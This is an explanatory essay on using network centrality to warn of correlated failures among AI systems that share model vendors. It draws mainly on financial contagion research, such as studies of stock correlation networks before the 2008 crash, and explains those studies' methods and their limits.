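# Network centrality as an early warning of correlated failures among AI systems, and what financial contagion models predict

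## What counts as a correlated failure, a central system and an early warning?

Network centrality is a family of scores that rate a node's position in a network. Sociologists developed many of them to find influential people in social groups. Economists later applied them to banks and stocks, partly hoping to spot crises in advance. A 2017 study of US stocks found that one bank had become unusually central in a network of price dependence well before the 2008 crash. AI systems also depend on one another and on a few common suppliers, so centrality might have two uses for them, and a score that is good for one can be useless for the other. It might identify the AI systems whose failure would do the most damage, or it might change shortly before a failure and so give a warning.

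Four applications might all run on one vendor's language model. One summarises customers' letters, another answers questions about orders, a third checks refund claims against company policy, and the fourth pays the refunds. Together they are a fleet, which here means a set of AI systems in use at the same time, whether one organisation runs them or many do. If the vendor's model starts returning errors, all four applications stop.

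Something close to this happened on 29 July 2026. According to GitHub's *Incident with Copilot AI Model Providers* (2026), requests to Anthropic's Fable 5 model in Copilot, GitHub's programming assistant, began to fail at 19:45 UTC, with a peak failure rate of 21%. GitHub blamed an upstream model provider. Cursor, a rival programming tool, had errors from Anthropic's models from 19:58, and Pingoru's *Elevated errors affecting Anthropic models* (2026) lists that incident as critical and lasting more than three hours. Copilot was less affected. Its other models stayed available, and the average failure rate across all Copilot requests was 0.006%.

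Insurers worry about the same arrangement on a larger scale. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) says Anthropic, OpenAI and Google hold 80% of the market, and warns that a flaw at one of them could quickly reach every application that uses its interface. It also says each provider maintains several model families with different failure modes, which should limit the damage. That protection was partial at best on 29 July, when Anthropic reported elevated errors across multiple models, according to Pulsetic's *Claude Status · History · Incident #6018* (2026).

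### Failing together more than chance allows

Failures are correlated when they occur together more often than they would if each system failed independently. Suppose each of the four applications is down for 1% of all hours. If their faults are independent, all four are down together in one hour out of 100 million, or about one hour every 11,400 years. Now suppose half of each application's downtime comes from vendor outages that take down all four at once. Each application is still down 1% of the time, so testing them one at a time would reveal no difference, but all four are now down together for about 44 hours a year.

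An average of 0.04 applications are down in a given hour, whether the faults are independent or the vendor causes half of them. The two cases differ in the worst hours, which risk managers measure with expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst few per cent of cases. Over the worst 1% of hours, an average of about 1.1 applications are down if the faults are independent, and about 2.5 if the vendor causes half.

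Systems can also fail together by giving the same wrong answer, but this is harder to compare with chance. Two models that each get 10% of four-option questions wrong will, by chance, both be wrong on 1% of the questions and pick the same wrong option on about a third of those. Weaker models will match by chance more often, so the baseline has to be calculated for each pair. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) reports from earlier experiments that models from different providers choose identical wrong answers more often than this baseline predicts. Buying from two vendors may therefore give less protection than it appears to.

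### Common cause or cascade

The vendor outage is a common-cause failure, in which several systems fail because something they all rely on fails. The IAEA, the international nuclear agency, defines such events as "multiple failures of components from shared root causes". The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, also counts components with a deficiency that would have made them fail if used. That seems a sensible rule for AI as well. If nobody used the refund checker during the outage, its log would contain no errors, even though the checker would have failed if someone had used it.

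The applications might instead read each other's output. The summariser passes its summary to the order assistant, which passes an account of the order to the refund checker, which tells the payment application what to pay. The vendor's model is online, but the summariser misreads £40 as £400, none of the other applications catches the error, and the company pays out ten times the correct amount. This is a cascade, a failure that passes from one system to the next along links between them. The classic cases are in electricity grids. Alberta's grid operator defines a cascade as "the uncontrolled successive loss of system elements", a definition reproduced in Fraunhofer's *Cascading Failure*.

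The reach of a cascade depends on its branching ratio, the average number of further failures that one failure directly causes. A cascade tends to die out if the ratio is below one, but can grow until few systems remain to fail if it is above one. The reach of a vendor outage depends instead on how many applications rely on the vendor, so cutting every link between the applications would not reduce it. A second vendor would have helped during the outage but done little about the £400.

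Writers on AI often use the same word for cascades and common-cause failures. In *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) describe a true cascade, in which power cuts cause internet outages that cause further power cuts. They then apply the same term to a minor defect in one model that turns up in every product based on it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly describes a model's faults as propagating across the applications that depend on it. A fault in a shared model can affect all these applications without anything passing between them, so these are common-cause failures, and a model of contagion between applications would misdescribe them.

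Timestamps alone do not show which of the two has happened. On 29 July the start times were 19:45 for Copilot, 19:49 for Anthropic (apparently on the same clock) and 19:58 for Cursor. Copilot and Cursor both blamed Anthropic, their supplier, and the gaps probably reflect when each company noticed or dated the fault. Someone with only the three times might wrongly conclude that the trouble began at Copilot and spread to Anthropic.

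It is harder to tell whether the outages of 3 September 2026 shared a cause. ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all went down that morning, which Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, called unusual. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reports that OpenAI blamed a routing error, Anthropic an infrastructure issue, and SpaceXAI, which develops Grok, an outage at its Memphis computing centre. SpaceXAI apologised to its "impacted compute partners". ITPro's *AI is increasingly becoming operational infrastructure rather than a productivity add on* points out that Anthropic has a deal to rent computing capacity from SpaceX, so Claude and Grok may have had a common cause. ITPro also relays a guess from social media that people who lost Claude and Grok switched to ChatGPT and overloaded it, which would make its failure the last step in a cascade. A routing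 error does not sound like overload, though ChatGPT had a second spell of errors later. The timing may also have been a coincidence, and the public information available to Xinhua did not confirm a common cause.

### Three networks from the same four applications

A central system is central in some particular network, and the four applications give a different network depending on what the links record.

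A dependency network records what relies on what. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) build one from organisations, with arrows running from supplier to user. A supplier's descendants are all the organisations you can reach by following the arrows from it, and trouble at the supplier may affect any of them. For the four applications, this network is a star, with the vendor in the middle and an arrow from it to each application.

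In a co-movement network, analysts infer links from outcomes that vary together, such as stock returns or errors. Suppose someone records every hour whether each application is up, and links any two whose failures coincide more often than chance would explain. Vendor outages hit all four applications, so all six pairs are linked and the applications are equally central. The vendor matters most, but it is missing from the network because nobody recorded its status.

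Analysts often reduce a dense network like this to its minimum spanning tree, the set of N−1 links that connects all N nodes with the smallest total distance, where a higher correlation means a shorter distance. If the four applications are equally correlated, sixteen trees are equally short, and four of them are stars with one application at the centre. Which tree the analysis produces then depends on noise in the data, so an application can look like a hub even though it is no more central than the others.

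Co-movement can also link systems that have no documented supplier in common. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors, although three different companies develop them. These correlations need a baseline, because error here means the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is 1 or 0. Two models with no information about the questions would have perfectly correlated errors if they both answered 50% every time.

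*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), which studied language-model agents in financial markets, gives better evidence that company labels can be misleading. It found that two highly capable models from different companies were more correlated than two weaker models from the same company. It is an open question whether this holds outside markets. If it does, a map of who buys from whom would miss much of the risk.

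An interaction network records whose output each agent reads or acts on. It has no links when the four applications work separately. In the refund example, it is a chain of three arrows from the summariser to the payment application. The vendor is again absent because it supplies the model but takes no part in the exchange.

### Five centrality scores on a star

The star is small enough to work out by hand. We ignore the direction of the arrows for now and set Aᵢⱼ = 1 if a link joins nodes i and j, and 0 if not.

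Degree centrality is the number of links a node has:

kᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ

The vendor scores 4 and each application scores 1.

Eigenvector centrality also takes account of whom a node has links to. A node's score is proportional to the sum of its neighbours' scores:

λxᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼxⱼ

Here λ is the largest eigenvalue of the table of links A, the value for which all the scores can be positive. If the vendor's score is v and each application's score is a, the equations are λv = 4a and λa = v. These give λ² = 4, so λ = 2 and v = 2a. The vendor has four times as many links as an application but only twice the score, because its neighbours have low scores.

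Katz centrality gives every node a starting score of 1 and adds a fraction α of its neighbours' scores:

xᵢ = 1 + α Σⱼ Aᵢⱼxⱼ

Katz centrality also counts indirect connections, multiplying their weight by a fraction α for each further step, so it can also measure the damage when failures spread. The fraction α must be below 1/λ, which is 0.5 for the star, or the sum over ever longer routes grows without limit. With α = 0.25, the vendor scores about 2.67 and each application about 1.67.

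PageRank, which Google devised to rank web pages, divides each node's score equally among its neighbours, so a link from a node with many links carries a smaller share of that node's score. Every node also receives a small equal amount. With the usual setting of 85% of the score passing along links, the vendor gets 0.48 of the total and each application 0.13.

Betweenness centrality counts the pairs of other nodes whose shortest connecting path runs through a given node. If a pair has several equally short paths, each counts as a fraction. Four applications make six pairs, and every path between them runs through the vendor, so the vendor scores 6 and each application 0.

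All five scores pick the vendor when the arrows are ignored, but they no longer agree once the arrows are restored. If each node draws its score from the nodes that rely on it, Katz centrality still favours the vendor, by 2 to 1 at α = 0.25, but with the arrows reversed it would rank the applications above the vendor. Eigenvector centrality breaks down because λ is now zero. The vendor's betweenness drops from 6 to 0 because no arrow leads into the vendor, so no route can pass through it. Betweenness is also misleading on the refund chain, where it favours the two applications in the middle and gives the summariser 0, although an error in the summariser can reach all the others.

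### Where the damage would start, and when

A ranking of nodes based on the right network and the right score can correctly show where the worst damage would start, but not when. The vendor's degree, for example, was 4 on the day before the outage, during it and on the day after.

A centrality score can help predict when failures will happen only if it is measured at many dates and changes before they occur. Cen and colleagues' network can be divided into dated snapshots to provide those measurements. But if the vendor's degree rises from 4 to 40, it has most likely gained customers. Its next outage will do more damage but may not come any sooner. Co-movement networks are more promising for predicting timing because their links change with behaviour even when contracts stay the same, though the links can also change for reasons unrelated to a coming failure.

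An early warning is a signal that changes long enough before an event for people to act, and that seldom changes when no event follows. Anyone who proposes one should therefore be able to give its lead time, its hit rate (the share of events preceded by an alarm) and its false-alarm rate (the share of quiet periods in which an alarm sounded).

The lead time needed depends on the response. Ten minutes might be enough for an operator who can switch to another model, but adding redundant endpoints, as GitHub planned after the July incident, would take far longer. Lead time also has to be measured from when the signal was available. GitHub dates the July failures from 19:45, but its first public notice appeared at 20:07, so a customer who relied on the status page could not have acted sooner.

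When serious joint failures are rare, even a modest false-alarm rate can make most alarms false. For example, a monitor might be checked once a week for 500 weeks, with a serious joint failure in five of them. With a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, it would sound an alarm in four of those five weeks and in about 50 of the other 495. The chance of a failure in a week with an alarm would then be about 7%.

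Studies often report AUROC, the chance that an indicator scores a randomly chosen true case above a randomly chosen false one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. AUROC does not depend on how rare failures are, so the monitor in this example could have a good AUROC and still overwhelm its operators with false alarms. AUROC can measure how well an indicator identifies dangerous nodes or dangerous weeks, but a high value for nodes is not evidence that the indicator can identify dangerous weeks.

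Finance is the natural comparison because it has the longest record of looking for warnings in networks. Financial regulators already monitor exposure across institutions as well as within each one, and *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* calls for similar audits of whole populations of AI models.

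## What did centrality do before the 2008 crash?

*Linear and nonlinear market correlations* (Haluszczynski, Laut and colleagues, 2017) followed 152 large US companies through three decades of share prices and drew a new network of them roughly every month. In late 2006 the bank JPMorgan became the most central stock in that network. Share prices peaked about a year later, in October 2007, and the crash sped up when the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008. The paper concluded that centrality "could potentially be used as some kind of an early warning indicator", and its evidence would not support a stronger claim.

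### From share prices to a tree

The 152 companies are those that stayed in the S&P 500, an index of the largest US companies, from January 1985 to December 2015. The study converts each stock's daily closing prices p into logarithmic returns, log pₜ − log pₜ₋₁, which are close to percentage changes when the moves are small. It then divides the returns into about 340 overlapping windows of 1,000 trading days, or about four years. Each window starts 20 trading days after the previous one, so neighbouring windows share 98% of their days.

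Within each window, the paper measured in two ways how strongly every pair of stocks depended on each other. The first, Pearson correlation (ρ), runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two series follow a straight-line relationship. It can miss other kinds of dependence. Suppose two stocks always make their large moves on the same days, but separate coin tosses decide whether each goes up or down. Their correlation is zero, even though a large move in one guarantees a large move in the other.

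Mutual information does detect this. It measures how much you learn about one series by knowing the other:

I(X,Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If large and small moves are equally common in the example, each stock has four equally likely outcomes (large or small, up or down), which is 2 bits. The pair has eight equally likely outcomes, or 3 bits, so the mutual information is 2 + 2 − 3 = 1 bit. The paper divides mutual information by √(H(X)H(Y)) to get a score between 0 and 1, here 0.5.

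To estimate the entropies of real returns, they sorted each stock's returns into 16 bins and counted how often each combination of bins occurred. Two stocks have 256 possible combinations but only 1,000 days of data, and such thin counts tend to make series look more dependent than they are. *Nonlinearity in stock networks* (2018) uses a rule of thumb that would allow fewer than 10 bins for a window of this length.

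The next step converts each measure of dependence into a distance. For mutual information, the distance is 1 − I. For Pearson correlation, it is √(2(1 − ρ)), which is 0 when ρ is 1 and about 1.41 when ρ is 0.

The 152 stocks make 11,476 pairs, and the minimum spanning tree keeps only 151 of them. The study builds it with Prim's algorithm, which starts from any one stock and repeatedly adds the shortest link between the tree and a stock outside it. The study uses this tree because it has no settings to choose, which makes trees from different years comparable. A stock's centrality is its degree in the tree divided by 152.

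### Removing the nonlinear part

Mutual information captures both linear and nonlinear dependence. To separate them, the study used surrogates, which are artificial return series that preserve only the linear dependence.

A Fourier transform rewrites a series as a sum of waves, each with an amplitude (its height) and a phase (where in its cycle it starts). The amplitudes determine how a stock's returns correlate with its own past returns. The correlation between two stocks depends on their amplitudes and on the differences between their phases. The paper therefore adds a random number to the phase of each wave, using the same number for the same wave in every stock, and transforms the result back into returns. This preserves the differences between phases, and so every Pearson correlation, but destroys nonlinear patterns such as shared days of large moves.

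The paper uses 20 sets of surrogates and averages the results. Where the real returns have more mutual information than the surrogates, it attributes the excess to nonlinear dependence.

### JPMorgan's rise and fall

General Electric was by far the most central stock until 2000. It lost the position during the dot-com crash, and PPG Industries, which supplies chemicals and specialty materials, held it until late 2006. JPMorgan then took over in the trees from Pearson correlation, mutual information and surrogates alike. In the mutual-information tree its centrality went up and down twice:

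| Period | Share prices | JPMorgan's centrality |
|---|---|---|
| Up to October 2006 | Rising | Rises to its peak |
| October 2006 to October 2007 | Rising to their peak | Falls sharply |
| October 2007 to September 2008 | Falling | Rises again |
| From September 2008 | Crashing | Falls, nearing the average in early 2009 |

The sharp fall before October 2007 appears only in the mutual information of the real returns, and the paper interprets this as a sign of strong nonlinear effects. In the two linear versions, based on Pearson correlation and on surrogates, JPMorgan's steepest fall seems to have begun in October 2007, just as prices turned.

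They also built a threshold network by linking the 20% of stock pairs with the strongest dependence. Unlike a tree, this network can contain loops, so a stock's neighbours can also be linked to one another. The clustering coefficient measures how often they are. JPMorgan's coefficient moved away from the average in 2005 and fell until the middle of 2007. Based on both results, Haluszczynski and colleagues describe JPMorgan as the "driving force" in the network while the subprime mortgage bubble grew.

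The clustering result adds less evidence than it seems to, because rising centrality and falling clustering could both reflect the same change. A stock that gains neighbours in many different industries will usually have a lower clustering coefficient, since few of those new neighbours are linked to one another.

### The number of links never changes

A tree on 152 nodes always has 151 links, whether the market is calm or in a panic. Each link has two ends, so the degrees always add up to 302 and average about 1.99. JPMorgan could therefore gain links only if other stocks lost the same number in total. Vandewalle, Brisbois and Tordoir, in *Self-organized critical topology of stock markets*, give the general formula for the average, 2(N − 1)/N, and note that it doesn't depend on the tree's shape.

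The threshold network has the same limitation. It always keeps 20% of the pairs, or about 2,295 links, so the average stock has about 30 neighbours however strong the dependence is. The clustering coefficient divides each link's weight by the largest weight in the network, so a proportional rise in all the weights would not change it either.

Degree therefore can't show a general rise in dependence in either network. If every correlation doubled, the pairs would keep their order, Prim's algorithm would choose the same 151 links, and every stock would have the same degree as before. This is a serious gap in a crisis indicator, because a crash consists largely of stocks moving together. The gap would be just as serious for AI systems. If a whole fleet switched to one vendor's model and began to fail together, the average degree in a tree built from the correlations between their errors would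 stay just below 2.

The tree does get shorter when correlations rise generally. Onnela, Chakraborti and colleagues, in *Dynamic asset trees and portfolio analysis*, studied 116 S&P 500 stocks from 1982 to 2000 and found a correlation of −0.96 between the average length of the tree's links and the average correlation between stocks. Haluszczynski and colleagues' warning came from a different measure, which compares the excess mutual information with the spread among the surrogates. It grew strongly from early 2008, after prices had peaked but before Lehman's collapse. They also calculated tree length and the average distance between all pairs, but neither provided the warning. In the average distance, the extra dependence that they call nonlinear appeared only from November 2008, two months after Lehman's collapse.

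### Why one stock becomes the hub

Degree can still show changes in which institutions are central, such as JPMorgan's rise. But an institution can be a hub in a co-movement network without causing the others to move.

*Topology of correlation based minimal spanning trees in real and model markets*, by Bonanno, Caldarelli and colleagues, simulates a market in which no stock influences any other. Each simulated stock partly follows the S&P 500 index and partly moves at random, with settings fitted to 1,071 real New York stocks from 1987 to 1998. The resulting trees were stars with General Electric at the centre, and the hub had 718 links on average. When the simulation left out the index, so that stocks moved only at random, the best-connected stock had about seven links.

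The star forms because, in this kind of market, the correlation between two stocks is the product of their correlations with the index. Every stock is therefore most strongly correlated with whichever other stock follows the index best, and links to that one. Suppose PPG has a correlation of 0.70 with the index and JPMorgan has 0.69. A third stock with a correlation of 0.50 then has 0.350 with PPG and 0.345 with JPMorgan, so it links to PPG, as does every other stock. If JPMorgan's correlation with the index rises by only 0.02, to 0.71, the other stocks link to it instead, and its degree jumps from 1 to 151.

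Real markets are less extreme. General Electric was also the hub of the real tree, but with 115 links, and many stocks grouped by industry. Bonanno and colleagues concluded that a single common factor cannot reproduce the structure of the real market. Such a factor still seems to partly explain which stocks become hubs. In *Topological Properties of the Minimal Spanning Tree in the Korean and American Stock Markets*, Eom, Oh and Kim found that among 400 S&P 500 stocks, those with more links were more correlated with the index. By their fitted curve, a stock with ten times as many links as another has only about 1.4 times its correlation with the index. So a modest change in how closely JPMorgan's shares followed the market might have been enough to make it the hub.

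Such small differences are hard to measure. *Spanning Trees and bootstrap reliability estimation in correlation based networks* (Tumminello, Coronnello and colleagues) approximates the error in a correlation as (1 − ρ²)/√T, where T is the number of days. For a correlation of 0.35 over 1,000 days, the error is about 0.03, several times the gap between PPG and JPMorgan in the example.

They also tested the links directly. From 748 days of returns for 300 New York stocks, they drew days at random with repeats to make 1,000 alternative histories, and built a tree from each. The average link in the original tree recurred in 63% of the new trees, and links between different sectors recurred in only 47%. In a similar exercise, *Bootstrap validation of links of a minimum spanning tree* (2018) found 3,357 different links across 1,000 resampled trees, although a single tree of 300 stocks has only 299.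 A large hub's links might be more stable than these averages, but Haluszczynski and colleagues give no error estimate for JPMorgan's degree to check this.

Their own surrogates suggest that estimation noise affects measures of position in the tree more than averages over all pairs. Surrogates contain only linear dependence, so with perfect estimates their trees should closely match the Pearson trees. Across all the windows, the correlation between the two versions was 0.99 for the average distance between stocks, 0.91 for betweenness centrality, and 0.83 for the average number of steps from the hub.

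The claim about nonlinear effects is also open to doubt. *Nonlinearity in stock networks* examined 89 large New York stocks from 2003 to 2013 and found that most of the apparent nonlinear dependence arose because individual stocks' returns are not normally distributed. Once the researchers rescaled each stock's returns to a normal distribution, mutual information followed correlation closely. Much of the remaining nonlinearity came from a few stocks that fell steeply in 2008, above all the insurer AIG. JPMorgan and Citigroup also showed relatively high nonlinearity. In a shorter period before the crisis, the mutual-information networks did not differ substantially from linear surrogates.

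That makes it less likely, but does not rule out, that nonlinear dependence explains the fall in JPMorgan's centrality from October 2006, because the tests covered properties of whole networks and not the degree of one stock. Haluszczynski and colleagues say a similar rescaling would not have changed their results much, but they do not show the comparison.

### Would it have worked as a warning in 2006?

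The lead time depends on how the windows are dated, and Haluszczynski and colleagues (2017) do not say which date they used. It was probably the last day of each window, since they report that the crash began to affect average distance in November 2008. In that case, the October 2006 peak was calculated from prices between about October 2002 and October 2006, and it came a year before the market's peak. Onnela and colleagues, whose approach they followed, dated an example tree by the middle of its window. If Haluszczynski and colleagues did the same, their October 2006 tree used prices up to about October 2008, and nobody could have drawn it until after Lehman's collapse.

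Four-year windows also make it hard to tell what caused a change. Onnela, Chakraborti and colleagues found in *Dynamic asset trees and Black Monday* that the crash of 19 October 1987 rearranged the tree at two dates, equally far before and after the crash, and that these dates moved closer together as the windows became shorter. This is what you would expect if the tree changes once when the crash enters the window and again when it leaves.

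JPMorgan's peak may be partly an effect of this kind. Share prices fell heavily in July and September 2002, near the end of the dot-com crash. If each window is dated by its last day, those falls left the data between about July and September 2006, just before JPMorgan's centrality peaked. The bank may have looked unusually central because an old crisis had dropped out of the data rather than because a new one was coming. Repeating the analysis with shorter windows would help show which explanation is right.

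Nobody in 2006 could have chosen this sample of companies either, because it includes only those that stayed in the index until the end of 2015. It leaves out every company that failed or was taken over before then, including Lehman. If the missing banks had been included, some of JPMorgan's links might have gone to one of them. *Linear and nonlinear causality in financial markets* (Ma, Prosperino and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up that shares two authors with the 2017 paper, also used only surviving companies and called the resulting bias negligible for its analysis. The bias is harder to dismiss when the question is which bank was most central before a crisis that destroyed several banks.

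JPMorgan also stood out only in hindsight. Some stock is always the most central, and with 152 stocks and several measures, at least one would probably do something suggestive in the years before a crash. JPMorgan seems significant because it is a bank and the crisis was a banking crisis. PPG had been the most central stock for several years before that, and the authors don't treat its position as a warning. The ranking also did not identify the company whose failure did the damage, since JPMorgan survived and Lehman was not in the network.

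Finding the same pattern elsewhere would best answer these doubts. The paper reports the same effects around the dot-com crash and, more weakly, in the recession of the early 1990s. It also reports that Goldman Sachs and Lehman behaved like JPMorgan in a different data set. Both claims are marked "results not shown", so readers cannot check whether those changes came before the falls in prices or during them.

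It is also unclear what should count as a warning. If high centrality is the warning, it would have appeared in 2006, faded during 2007 as the crisis approached, and returned once prices were already falling. If a fall from a peak is the warning, the mutual-information version gave about a year's notice of the market's peak, but the two linear versions gave none. A peak can also be recognised only after it has passed, so an observer in October 2006 could not yet have known that one had occurred.

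The paper sets no threshold for an alarm, so we can't count how often one would have sounded in the quiet years. It does report that tree length and the average number of steps from the hub did not change significantly around the fall of the Berlin Wall or the attacks of 11 September 2001. It is reassuring that these measures don't react to every dramatic event, but neither measures JPMorgan's centrality.

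### The profitable strategy did not use centrality

The same paper includes an investment strategy that made money in a test on past prices. The strategy used the strength of nonlinear correlation rather than centrality, so its profit doesn't support the centrality signal. This strength is the share of mutual information that the surrogates fail to reproduce. A score combined its current value, its level relative to a two-year average and its change over the past quarter. The strategy moved money into cash when nonlinear correlation was strong or rising, and borrowed to invest more when it was weak.

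The test ran from 1988 to 2016 and covered three indices (US shares, corporate bonds and government bonds) plus cash. Three indices leave little network structure to measure, because a tree on three nodes always has one node with two links and two nodes with one. The strategy beat the same portfolio without cash or borrowing by 62%. Part of that advantage came from borrowing, because the strategy had 120% of its money invested on average. Its advantage over a portfolio that always borrowed that much was about 18%.

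The strategy avoided much of the crash by holding only cash from September 2008 to February 2009, but this period began 11 months after prices peaked. The paper says that other settings also worked, but it reports no separate period kept back for testing. At most, the test supports nonlinear correlation as a guide to how much to invest.

Haluszczynski and colleagues planned to examine the early-warning idea further by tracking the average centrality of whole industries, which would have relied less on one stock chosen in hindsight. A later conference abstract, *Nonlinear correlations in financial markets* (Haluszczynski, Ma and Räth, 2020), repeats the claim about centrality with the same hedge and the same 2008 example, and mentions no new test. Ma and colleagues kept the 1,000-day windows but switched to measures of causality between pairs of stocks, which they also propose as early-warning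 indicators.

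## Has network structure warned of other financial crises?

Researchers have tested network indicators on other groups of stocks, on loans between banks and on investment between countries. Several indicators moved before the 2008 crisis. But most researchers studied only that crisis, in hindsight, and they often chose the indicator or its threshold knowing when the crisis had happened. There is somewhat better evidence that an institution's position in a network helps predict how much it will lose.

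### Links inferred from prices

Billio, Getmansky and colleagues (2012), in *Econometric measures of connectedness and systemic risk*, built networks from the monthly returns of 100 financial companies, the 25 largest banks, brokers, insurers and hedge funds. They fitted this equation to each pair of companies:

Rᵢ(t+1) = aᵢRᵢ(t) + bᵢⱼRⱼ(t) + error

If bᵢⱼ differs from zero by more than chance would explain, company j's return helps predict company i's return a month later, beyond what i's own return predicts. Economists call this Granger causality, although it shows prediction, not necessarily cause. Billio and colleagues drew an arrow from j to i in each such case, and repeated this for three-year windows from 1994 to 2008.

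The network had 583 links in 1994–1996 and 856 in 1996–1998, when the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management collapsed. It had 611 in 2002–2004 and 1,244 in 2006–2008. A test at the 5% level would produce about 495 links even among 100 unrelated companies, so most of the links in the quieter periods could be noise. The doubling by 2006–2008 is far too large to be noise, but that window includes the crisis itself.

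The window from July 2004 to June 2007 is a fairer test because it ended just before the crisis. The network had no more links in that window than chance could explain. It had been unusually dense in the window that ended in September 2005, so the danger would have seemed to be falling to anyone watching the network.

Companies' positions in the network were more informative. Billio and colleagues ranked the companies by their network scores in the window ending in June 2007, and compared this ranking with the largest percentage loss each suffered between July 2007 and December 2008. The rank correlation (Kendall's tau) was 0.17 for eigenvector centrality and 0.20 for the number of outgoing links. Ignoring ties, a correlation of 0.17 means that the more central of two randomly chosen companies had the larger loss about 58% of the time. The number of incoming links had no predictive value.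 These correlations are weak, and they involve the companies' own losses, which may differ from the damage they did to others.

The absorption ratio is a simpler price-based indicator. It is the share of the total variance in a set of returns that a few common factors, called principal components, can account for. If N returns have equal variance and every pair has the same correlation ρ, the first component's share is

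(1 + (N − 1)ρ) / N

For ten stocks, the ratio is 37% when ρ is 0.3 and 64% when ρ is 0.6. It therefore detects a general rise in dependence, unlike the average degree of a spanning tree.

Kritzman and colleagues reported in 2010 that the absorption ratio gave early warning of market turmoil, but later results are mixed. *Application of the Absorption Ratio to Illustrate Financial Connectedness and Interlinkages* (Apps, 2020) found no early warning among ten European banks and insurers. A single component already explained 70 to 80% of the variation in their returns, so the ratio may have had little room to rise. Civitarese (2016) reports that the US ratio helped predict the VIX, an index of expected share-price volatility, but that its effect on returns after 2002 was not strongly significant. In Billio and colleagues' data, the first component's share stayed high through 2005, slipped in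 2006 and 2007, and peaked in October 2008, a month after Lehman's collapse.

Spanning trees offer some support for JPMorgan's rise before the crisis, at least for its sector. *Interconnectedness as a measure of systemic risk potential in the S&P 500* (Metadjer and Raghavendra, 2016) built trees from 50 large US stocks. Financial companies became more central before the crisis, and the tree shortened sharply between January and October 2007, when the market peaked. The sector's centrality then collapsed as the crisis began.

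Which company was the hub depended heavily on the length of the window. With 400-day windows, a financial company was the hub about 52% of the time, although the most frequent hub was Cisco, a networking equipment maker. With 100-day windows, financial companies' share fell to 35%, and no company was the hub even 10% of the time. One company's centrality would be hard to use as a warning signal if it depended this much on the window.

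### Volatility can raise correlation on its own

A more basic objection to price-based networks is that the correlation between two markets rises when one becomes more volatile, even if the link between them stays the same, as Forbes and Rigobon showed in *No Contagion, Only Interdependence* (1999).

Suppose market y moves by half as much as market x, plus some independent noise:

y = 0.5x + e

In calm times, x has a variance of 1 and the noise has a variance of 0.75. The variance of y is then 0.25 + 0.75 = 1, and the correlation is 0.50. If x's volatility doubles, its variance rises to 4. The variance of y rises to 0.25 × 4 + 0.75 = 1.75, and the covariance rises to 0.5 × 4 = 2. The correlation becomes 2/√(4 × 1.75), or about 0.76. Each move in x still moves y by half as much, but x's moves now account for a larger share of y's variance.

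Forbes and Rigobon give a correction. If ρ* is the measured correlation and δ is the proportional increase in x's variance, the underlying correlation is

ρ = ρ* / √(1 + δ(1 − ρ*²))

In the example δ is 3, because the variance rose from 1 to 4, and the formula turns 0.76 back into 0.50.

They applied the correction to the Hong Kong stock market crash of October 1997. Before the correction, Hong Kong's correlation with 15 of 27 other markets rose significantly in the month after the crash began, which many economists would have called contagion. After the correction, only the correlation with Italy did. The correlation with the Netherlands, for example, was 0.35 over the full period and 0.74 in that month, but the correction reduced the second figure to 0.40. The results were similar for the US crash of 1987 and the Mexican crisis of 1994.

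"No contagion" is probably too strong a conclusion. A single month of turmoil gives imprecise estimates, so the test could miss large changes. Hong Kong's corrected correlation with France doubled from 0.30 to 0.60, but the increase was not statistically significant. Forbes and Rigobon acknowledge that the formula also assumes that y does not affect x and that no unobserved factor moves both. In *Some Contagion, Some Interdependence*, Corsetti, Pericoli and Sbracia used a more general test, with values they considered plausible for the size of Hong Kong's own shocks, and found contagion in 5 of 17 countries.

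Other methods of measuring co-movement have the same problem. In a later review, *Contagion, spillover, and interdependence*, Rigobón (2019) argues that missing variables and feedback between markets combine with changing volatility to produce biases that vary over time. The review covers correlations, several kinds of regression, and principal components, which the absorption ratio uses. Billio and colleagues divided each company's returns by their estimated volatility, but this would not fully remove the effect. When company j's returns swing more widely relative to company i's noise, the same underlying link becomes easier to detect, and more arrows appear.

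The same bias makes dependence look weaker than it is when markets are calm, which may be one reason Billio and colleagues' network looked so ordinary in June 2007.

An investor who holds both x and y loses money when they fall together, whatever the reason for the higher correlation, so the raw correlation is useful for measuring current risk. But if it rises only because volatility has risen, you could watch volatility instead of the network, so a price-based network indicator needs to do better than volatility alone.

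### Networks of loans and investments

Records of loans avoid this problem, because swings in share prices don't change the size of a loan. But they have other problems, as two indicators in *Cross-border Portfolio Investment Networks and Indicators for Financial Crises* (Joseph, Joseph and Chen, 2018) show. The paper's networks record how much investors in each country hold in other countries' shares and long-term bonds, measured once a year from 2002 to 2012.

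The first indicator is algebraic connectivity, which measures how close a network is to splitting in two. It is the second-smallest eigenvalue of the Laplacian, a matrix built from the network's links, and it is zero when the network has split. In the network of shareholdings, it fell close to zero at the start of 2005 and reached its lowest point at the start of 2007.

The drop came more than two years before the crisis, but it reflected a local weakness. Removing either Bahrain or Kuwait eliminated the drop, and neither country was central to the network. Joseph and colleagues caution against linking the drop directly to the crisis.

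The second indicator uses the density of the bond network, the share of possible links that exist, to estimate the size of the market in credit default swaps through a fitted model. These contracts insure against a borrower's default, and they helped to spread losses in 2008. The indicator gives a warning when the estimate exceeds a set fraction of world GDP. Joseph and colleagues report that warnings come 6 to 12 months ahead, and any threshold from 0.53 to 0.85 would have produced one at the start of 2007.

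However, they had compared eight economic yardsticks, including world GDP, to find those that would have given a clear signal before 2008. They could test the alarm only on the same crisis they had used to help design it.

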